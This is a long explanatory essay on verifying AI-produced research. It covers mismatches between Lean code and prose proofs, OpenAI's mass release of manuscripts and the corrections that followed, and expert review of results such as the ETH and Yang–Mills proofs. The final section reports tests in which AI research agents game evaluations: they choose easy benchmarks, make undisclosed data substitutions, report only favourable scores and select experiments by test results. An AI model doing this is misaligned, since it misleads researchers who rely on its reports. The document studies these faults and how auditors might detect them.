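Here ‖*F*‖ₘ is the largest size reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, and the constants *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ do not depend on *F*. The paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of *D*⁻¹*F*, while the estimate in the Lean code uses five. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and does not prove the paper's.

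The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it leaves a larger power of |*k*| for the final sum. Both proofs break *F* into waves with different frequencies *k*. If *r* derivatives of *F* are bounded, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^*r*. Taking *m* derivatives uses up *m* of these powers, and reversing *D* uses up one more. In two dimensions, the remaining power must be greater than 2 for the sizes of the waves to add up to a finite total. The paper leaves a power of 3, so it needs *m* + 1 + 3 = *m* + 4 derivatives. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary theorem that leaves a power of 4, so it needs *m* + 1 + 4 = *m* + 5.

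Both counts work, so the mismatch is no reason to suspect an error in the paper's estimate. *F* is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order and either estimate applies to it. The difference would matter only if a later step in the paper relied on needing only four derivatives.

In the second example, the Lean proof departs further from the paper. The paper bounds a pressure term to show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The bound in Lean also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and no simple step turns it into the paper's version. The Lean proof also replaces a published theorem cited in the paper with a different argument that needs only a simpler fact.

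Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the researchers noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. The paper presents two examples, but the researchers think there are probably more, both in this proof and in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which they have examined only briefly.

Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean code does not certify the argument in OpenAI's paper. They say they are not claiming that the argument is wrong, and they accept that the code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen also thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, though a different one from the paper's.

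OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, since one model found the proof and another formalised it. But by offering this explanation, OpenAI concedes the main criticism. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that nobody has written up for readers, not the one OpenAI wrote up.

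### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that better software cannot fully solve the problem. They consider a large family of texts like the one about *N*. Each text uses the smallest *n* for which a particular equation has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator must determine whether such an *n* exists, because it should reject the text if there is none.

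Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Deciding whether some value of *n* makes an equation unsolvable is even harder. This is easy for *x* + *y* = *n*, but even a machine that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, could not do it for every equation. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to obtain versions of the question that become harder without limit.

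No translator can take every possible text and always return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. The paper that proves this calls faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem", which sounds as though AI could never do it. But the theorem allows a translator that is reliable on the papers mathematicians actually write, or one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell.

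Such a translator could still be useful. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every text, but it does not set a minimum error rate for ordinary papers. Mathematicians normally prove that a number exists before they use it, and a translator can require that proof, as `Nat.find` does. People cannot answer all of these undecidable questions either, yet they have formalised a great deal of mathematics. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper have nothing to do with undecidable equations. They more likely arose because nothing forced the Lean proof to follow the paper, which engineers can change. Bastounis and colleagues say they will publish designs for more trustworthy translators.

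### Remedies

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, but can skip the proof because the kernel checks it. A strange lemma in the middle of a Lean proof is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the kernel has checked that the lemma is true as stated and that the theorem follows.

The amount to read therefore depends on the theorem, not on the length of its proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The code has 13 million lines, about seven times as many as mathlib had in February, but the theorem itself fits on a line or two and uses only natural numbers, addition and powers. The Navier–Stokes theorem takes more reading, because the reader has to check how the code defines a smooth force, finite energy and the breakdown of a solution.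 In some of the most advanced areas of mathematics, just stating a theorem requires long chains of definitions.

A comparator automates part of this check. People first agree on a file that contains the theorem and its definitions but no proof. The AI system then submits a file, and the comparator tests whether that file proves exactly the agreed statement, using the same definitions, no placeholders and only the permitted axioms. This prevents the system from substituting an easier theorem. It also means specialists need to review the statement only once, however many proofs are submitted.

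The agreed statement may still be wrong. Erdős misstated problem 75 himself, so a comparator that used his wording would have accepted a solution to the wrong problem. Comparators also work best for well-known problems. An unsupervised system that chooses its own question will usually write its own formal statement too, with no agreed version to compare it with.

To guard against bugs in Lean, programmers can write an independent kernel in another language and use it to recheck the same proof. A false theorem would pass only if the same proof triggered a bug in both kernels. Rechecking is an easy precaution for an important result, but it cannot catch an error in translating the theorem into Lean, because both kernels check the same formal statement.

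Authors can add metadata that connects a paper to its code, such as a tag on each lemma with the name of the matching Lean theorem. Bastounis and colleagues had to search OpenAI's code for the theorem that most resembled the paper's estimate. They also found a version of the pressure estimate that the final Lean proof does not appear to use, so a reader could have spent days comparing the wrong version. With tags, software could list lemmas with no Lean counterpart and check that each named theorem contributes to the main result. However, a tag can be wrong, and someone still has to compare the two versions of each lemma.

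AI can help with that comparison. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of their two examples, and it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told the model that they suspected a faulty translation, and because such a prompt may also produce false alarms, they checked its answers by hand. AI checkers may also approve translations that are badly wrong, as Meta's textbooks show. AI comparison is therefore more useful for finding places a person should examine than for declaring a translation faithful.

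Another approach is to write the paper from the Lean proof. Lee mentions an early case, Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, the Aristotle system translated it into Lean, and Sothanaphan, one of the people involved, published a write-up of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating a proof back into prose can also introduce errors, so the new text needs the same scrutiny. This approach doesn't guarantee a correct paper, but the writer starts with an argument that Lean has checked, and a reader who doubts a step can look up the corresponding code.

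### How much human reading remains

The remaining work depends on what a reader wants to find out:

| Question | What software can establish | What people still have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement and its definitions |
| Is the proof in the paper correct? | The steps for which the code and the paper agree | Each step beside its Lean version, or the whole paper |
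| Is the result new and important? | Very little | The earlier literature |

An expert might finish the first task in an afternoon for a famous theorem with a simple statement. The second can take as long as ordinary peer review, so Bastounis and colleagues argue that papers with Lean proofs should go through the same review as any others. Hindustan Times reported that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, made a similar complaint at a meeting in October 2026, saying that AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

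Readers who turn to the code for an explanation may find it unnecessarily long. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib. People writing Lean proofs often state an intermediate claim so that they can prove it once and use it several times, which should make the whole proof shorter. In OpenAI's projects, 40 percent of proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much each proof could shrink if every repeated piece were proved only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, and mathlib's achieved 73 percent.

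Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors edit the code so that others can reuse it. Part of the gap also comes from OpenAI's heavier use of automatic tactics. Among proofs that use none, the figures are 55 and 86 percent. But the results match the experience of people who work with such code. Lee, who helps maintain a project on sphere packing, says AI contributions are often "messy" and in need of human refinement.

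These figures do not capture one benefit of formalising proofs by hand, which is that someone has to read the original closely. People who do this also change arguments when another route is easier, but they usually know where they have departed from the original, and they can tell the author if they find a mistake. A mismatch between prose and code is therefore an old problem, but it was less dangerous when every formal proof had at least one careful human reader. With an unsupervised system, a paper can have a valid Lean certificate before anyone has read the prose or the code.

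## Checking AI mathematics by expert readers

Referees, the specialists who review papers for journals, look for errors. A proof assistant such as Lean can do this more reliably once someone has translated the proof into its formal language. Unlike Lean, referees also judge whether the theorem means what the paper claims, whether the authors have credited earlier work, how important the result is, and whether other mathematicians can use the argument.

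Recognising an important result in a long paper can depend on an expert reader. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a long preprint on how quickly a computer can multiply square matrices. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that an intermediate step contained a separate theorem about a much simpler task, checking whether a list of *n* items contains duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the step implies that any circuit of logic gates for this task needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some constant *a* above zero. Earlier results for comparable problems had shown only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to *n*, and the question had been open since the early 1970s.

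OpenAI had not presented this as a discovery, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. In a Lean file, such a step would look like any other lemma. The theorem is still only a claim, because the paper's Lean version does not fully cover it and a separate preprint stating the theorem, dated 4 December, has not been peer reviewed.

Even the best-prepared reader needs time to understand a new AI proof. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem about repeated quantum games and left the strong version open. OpenAI's model later proved the strong version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is supposed to be a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. He could already see that it starts where his paper stopped and then gets past the limits of his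 method. Few other readers could have identified the new part of the argument so quickly.

### First Proof

First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems, was an early test of expert grading. Leading specialists set problems they had already solved, at least a couple of which had been open for years. Each problem required a complete argument in a specialised field, so only people who knew that field could grade the attempts.

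OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that five of them had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review. It had also thought a sixth, its attempt at problem 2, was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

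These grades are OpenAI's own reading of the feedback, not official marks. People also helped the model more than "autonomous" implies. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after expert feedback, and had ChatGPT check its work. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

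The reversal on problem 2 happened under unusually good conditions. There were only ten proofs to read, the people who set the problems knew the answers, and other experts were eager to look at the proofs. OpenAI's release in October had none of these advantages.

### The release of 6 October

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October fall into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the manuscripts would cover about 9 percent of the problems.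 That figure can't be read as a success rate, because families and problems may not match one to one and the model may have solved other problems whose results OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a region that gets steadily thinner higher up the complex plane. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had proved this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". The manuscript was also one of the exceptions to OpenAI's usual single-prompt procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it readable.

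The Indian Express reports that 300 of the main results, about 42 percent, had a Lean version. The rest depended entirely on readers for checking.

### The sign error and other corrections

Only one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October contained the sign error. The other two failed because they used a construction that depended on the faulty argument, but nobody reported a separate mistake in either. Retraction Watch links to the notice for one of the three, on "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". Mathematicians use these special classes on eight-dimensional geometric objects to test the Hodge conjecture. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the withdrawn manuscripts came from the part of the release that had no Lean proofs.

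Errors can spread quickly through papers that build on one another. Suppose that each manuscript has a 3 percent chance of containing a fatal error of its own, and that one manuscript relies on four others. The chance that all five are sound is 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, so the last manuscript has about a 14 percent chance of containing or relying on a fatal error. Human mathematics has the same weakness, but other people usually have years to read a paper before later work depends on it. Here the original paper and the ones that rely on it appeared on the same day.

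OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes: repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation. Some of these changes are routine, but the repaired proofs had been faulty. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, within a day. That figure includes only the problems found by then, so it is a poor guide to how many remain.

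By about 12 October the repository listed 719 manuscripts. OpenAI says it records each correction as a new version and keeps the old ones public, so readers can see what changed. It also promised to add more Lean proofs, and attempting them may uncover further errors.

Readers who tried to assess the release described a slow and uneven process. The Lean specialist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal proof. It is unclear whether he meant one of the seven or one of the 30, but either proportion is well below that of the whole release. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

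The quality of the writing varied as much as that of the mathematics. A second Infobae report quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other authors better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

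Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Readers would then have started with a smaller and safer batch, which would probably have excluded the three that failed.

### What the advisory group asked for

Mathematicians had started to organise before the October release. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 people signed a statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which criticised OpenAI for publishing too quickly to write the work up properly or cite what it relied on. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence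 (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* states that OpenAI formed the group. The group's own website describes it differently, as nine unpaid members who offer advice to any AI company. They include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They have no power over what a company does with their advice.

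Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, argues that mathematicians who refuse to say how a company should publish its results can hardly complain about how it does so. He also thinks a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch. Jérôme Buzzi, replying under the post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

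More than 600 people answered the group's request for comments. On 29 September the group published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks AI laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice for laboratories that continue anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should publish it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. A longer set of recommendations covers results that nobody yet understands, as is usually the case when a system has worked without supervision.

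OpenAI said that it had followed the group's guidelines in October. It followed some of them, as a comparison with the published details shows:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite every related idea, even if the model found it independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a clear introduction | Released texts of uneven quality and promised better exposition in future |
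| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, with permanent identifiers and recorded changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with version histories and instructions for citation, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for ten families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computing, but no figure for each problem |
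| Formalise as far as possible and state what remains unchecked | Formalised about 42 percent of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems, but did not publish the unsolved ones |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, through independent non-profit institutions | Promised workshops and conferences, and later gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation |

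Engadget reported that OpenAI withheld the prompts, but thezvi quotes what seems to be a line from one, an instruction to solve each problem even if it was "open". One line isn't enough to tell whether the prompt also contained mathematical hints.

Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish a list of the model's failures, which would show specialists which problems are still hard for it and help them judge how surprising each success is. Several mathematicians also told Scientific American that some of the solved questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, then before the results appeared, no person had judged whether those questions were worth answering.

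AGMAI has not endorsed the results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process in which people need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics.

### A review of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI tried another way of releasing the three results that it announced on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the manuscripts. The shepherds recommended a different approach for each result.

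They advised immediately publishing the raw text of the mathematical one, which concerns how waves spread and implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and Wang received a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for that work.

The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts. Faster methods exist, but under ETH the time must still grow exponentially, meaning that for some fixed number *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can always finish within *c*^*n* steps.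 An algorithm that took about 2^√*n* steps, for example, would refute ETH. With 10,000 variables, it would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, which would still be far too slow to run.

Hundreds of papers assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that other problems are hard. A disproof leaves their reasoning intact but removes the assumption their conclusions depend on. It does not settle the more famous P versus NP question, because the new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time.

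OpenAI published the paper and a Lean version immediately, as the reviewers had asked. Inc. Russia names the reviewers as Ryan Williams and two researchers who helped formulate the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. Anthropic announced its own disproof at about the same time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, though the weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH. The code and the prose also differ in the Navier–Stokes paper.

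The three reviewers also published an open letter about their own role. They asked what rules should govern early access to AI results and conflicts of interest, how the community should credit people who check and explain such results, and how it should support students while research methods change so fast. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Williams, who had long doubted ETH, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, and worried that people might be left mainly to verify what AI finds.

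On 7 November the result was still awaiting the experts' verdict (*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, 2026). Later that month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a different, 18-page disproof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement quoted by Cook in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they say that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

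Their paper is also a preprint and needs checking. But a specialist can read 18 pages closely, and a second argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that the first rests on a hidden mistake. The version written for people appeared about a month after the AI proofs. That is encouraging, but many experts wanted to understand this result, and most of the 719 manuscripts will not attract that much attention.

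### The Yang–Mills proof

The third announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part for pure Yang–Mills theory, but not the mass gap. It also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics.

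OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists instead of publishing it: Michael Douglas, the Nobel laureate David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The day before the announcement, AGMAI had advised against this kind of arrangement. It objected that a few people would get access before everyone else, that outsiders could not see how the company chose them, and that their reputations would lend credibility to claims others could not check. On 26 October it called for immediate publication and said it saw no scientific reason for delay.

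The five physicists first checked whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were the standard ones. On 10 November they said they were satisfied with the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. They published the code, which is about a million lines long, but still held back the prose proof. They could vouch for the theorem but not explain why it is true. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

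On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues released everything they had. Their statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), disclosed two problems that Lean could not have detected. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof also failed to properly credit the earlier work on which it rests.

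Douglas and colleagues think these findings justify holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can appear with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to the few days a preprint server holds submissions for moderation. A commenter under *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejected the comparison because moderators do not publish a paper's title and abstract while holding back its text. OpenAI had already announced its conclusion publicly. Delaying the announcement too would have met most of this objection, but OpenAI would have lost a month of publicity.

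Some experts still dispute what the theorem means. The official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. A weak existence proof shows that one can select approximations from a sequence that converge to a limit, without showing what the limit is like. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … never settles down, but its odd terms converge to 1 and its even terms to −1. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only weak existence and that its announcement was therefore misleading.

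Jaffe helped write the exclusion and was on the committee, so the committee is unlikely to have overlooked it. Witten, who was not on the committee, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but does not expect it to change how physicists work. He also gives much of the credit to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s, and believes that ten people like him would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The pure Yang–Mills result therefore has substantial support, but it is less clear that it solves half of a Millennium problem.

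The claims about other theories have much less support. The committee released the remaining material marked as unassessed. Woit calls the available assessments highly incomplete and objects that the "completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

### Whether people need to understand a proof

The Riemann hypothesis raised the question of understanding most sharply. When Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November, he released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof checkers. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* reports that a day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.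 The checks and this endorsement are far better evidence than the early press summaries offered.

This certificate was useful almost at once. On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Nielsen, who describes herself as a graduate student in physics, claimed that the proof had a potentially fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely among people sceptical of AI. Specialists might have needed months to answer her if this had been an ordinary proof of comparable length, but they could point to several programs that had checked every step. These checks do not explain how the proof works, however. Alpöge, who says he guided the early stages before Claude "far outpaced" him, expects others to simplify the argument massively.

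Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when only a machine has followed a proof. Some already celebrate the results themselves. Michael Douglas, who is also on the Yang–Mills committee, said the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes Gowers as saying he would have accepted the unit-distance disproof in May for the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. Knowing whether a conjecture is true is useful even to people who have not followed the proof. For instance, a computer scientist can stop relying on ETH today and work out the new algorithm later.

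Terence Tao, by contrast, sees solving problems as a means to other ends. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide travelers but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and an automated tool that solves a problem too soon may prevent them from exploring other routes. He said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" is actively harmful to mathematics in the long term. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan similarly holds that the value of a theorem lies in the intuition and techniques its proof gives others.

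These views conflict less than they seem to. A published solution doesn't stop anyone from looking for another proof, as Mazor and Pass showed within a month. But Tao is also concerned about incentives. A young mathematician has less reason to spend three years on a problem if the answer may appear overnight, and universities have mostly rewarded whoever proves a result first. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science said that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

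The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, describing the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power, not of scholarship. A boycott would deny the company free expert labour and the endorsement that comes with it. It would also leave fewer people to catch errors in manuscripts that are already public, which other researchers may rely on even if no one has checked them.

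Long before language models existed, there were proofs that nobody could fully check, such as that of the Kepler conjecture. But the author could usually answer questions, explain the main idea in a seminar and say which steps had been hardest. When an unsupervised system produces a proof, even the people who release it may need someone else to explain it. Thomas Bloom wrote of the unit-distance disproof in May that people still had a vital part in "discussing, digesting, and improving" it. Nine mathematicians did that for a single result. Hundreds of manuscripts would need many more people, few of whom can expect a publication of their own.

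### Giving readers credit

Thirty-two people from universities, government and industry met at a Harvard University summit on 22 and 23 October, and addressed most of their immediate proposals to mathematics departments. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less weight on being first to prove a result, particularly when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort. It recommends that departments instead give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, asking good new questions, and building formal libraries.

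The summit participants also want to protect people whose work an AI system overtakes. They want departments to value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when an AI result overlaps them. They suggest that job applicants might leave future plans out of their research statements during the transition, presumably because a model could make the plans obsolete before the applicant starts work. They also asked the community to preserve ways to contribute that do not require AI tools.

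One proposal would reward clear writing through citations. A new exposition would cite the earlier ones, but a paper that only uses a result would cite the account most helpful to its readers. A mathematician who wrote the first comprehensible version of an AI proof could then receive most of the later citations. Universities would still have to count these citations when they hire, and the report acknowledges that the changes may at first give academic staff more work.

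The summit accepted authorship by large collaborations in which each participant has a stated role. Where the roles are not clearly separate, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The report adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. Nobody meets that standard for a manuscript generated from a single prompt until a mathematician has worked through it.

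## Checking AI results in experimental and data sciences

No program can verify an experimental result the way Lean verifies a proof. Whether a trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, depends on who took part, how the researchers measured the effect, which readings they left out and what else changed during the trial. A paper reports only some of this, and even a complete account would not establish whether the instruments were accurate.

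Software can still check parts of an empirical paper, such as by rerunning the code to see whether it produces the published numbers, or by recalculating a statistic from a table. But code that tests the wrong thing will produce the same wrong answer every time. To find out whether the claim is true, someone has to examine the data and the choices behind the numbers, or repeat the work.

### Four common faults

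Four faults can make a machine-learning result misleading even when every number in the paper is genuine:

- Convenient choice of benchmark: a benchmark is a standard dataset and task for comparing methods. If a new method beats the old one on 4 benchmarks out of 20 and loses on the other 16, a paper that reports only the four makes it look like an improvement.
- Data leakage: information about the test examples reaches the model during training. Suppose a model for yes-or-no questions has only memorised its training examples, so it scores 50 percent on new ones. If 57 percent of the test examples were also in the training data, as in the AI Scientist's workshop paper, it would get all of those right and half of the rest, for a score of 78.5 percent.
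- Misused metric: if 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99 percent accurate but finds none of the patients.
- Reporting only the best of many runs: suppose 20 versions of a program all guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. They will average 50 correct answers, but the best of them will typically get about 59. On a fresh set of questions, that version would fall back to about 50.

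Human researchers commit all of these faults too, but an agent can try 20 versions of an analysis in an afternoon, and without a supervisor nobody may know about the 19 it didn't report.

### Tests of two AI systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for these faults in Sakana's second AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that can take a project from plan to finished paper. They invented a task that could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". Because they made the data themselves, they knew what an honest result would look like.

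To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered each one 20 datasets of graded difficulty under random five-letter names, along with the best score that an earlier method had supposedly reached on each. The system had to pick four. Agent Laboratory made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82 percent of those it took the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist was more selective, with 47 percent of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when it wasn't given the earlier scores. Choosing easy datasets won't always make a new method look better, because they also leave less room to beat the earlier best, but it does hide how the method performs on hard cases.

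To detect leakage, the researchers mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80 or 70 percent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither the AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory seems to have looked at those labels. But the AI Scientist scored above the limit in five of its 20 runs, three times with 100 percent, after using only part of the data or making up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory made such substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist's papers also sometimes omitted them.

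The test for misused metrics offered two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Wrong labels in the test data made one score a few points lower than the other. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead, such as the training loss. These choices look careless rather than self-serving, but a reader could not tell which they were from the finished paper.

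The evidence was strongest for the fourth fault. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to decide which one to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound procedure would still choose the same experiment, because choosing by test score makes that score an overestimate of real performance.

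| Experiment selected, in 200 trials | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, especially the AI Scientist. The experiment does not measure how much this inflates the results in finished papers, which depends on how much the competing experiments differ by chance. Developers could fix this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

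### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults afterwards. They gave it instructions on what to look for and, for each fault, 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct judgements, paper alone | Correct judgements, with logs and code |
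|---|---|---|
| Convenient choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Only the best run reported | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. A human specialist might notice more, though the reviewers of the AI Scientist's workshop paper also missed its overlapping data. The systems rarely or never produced leakage or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted many of those cases by hand. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

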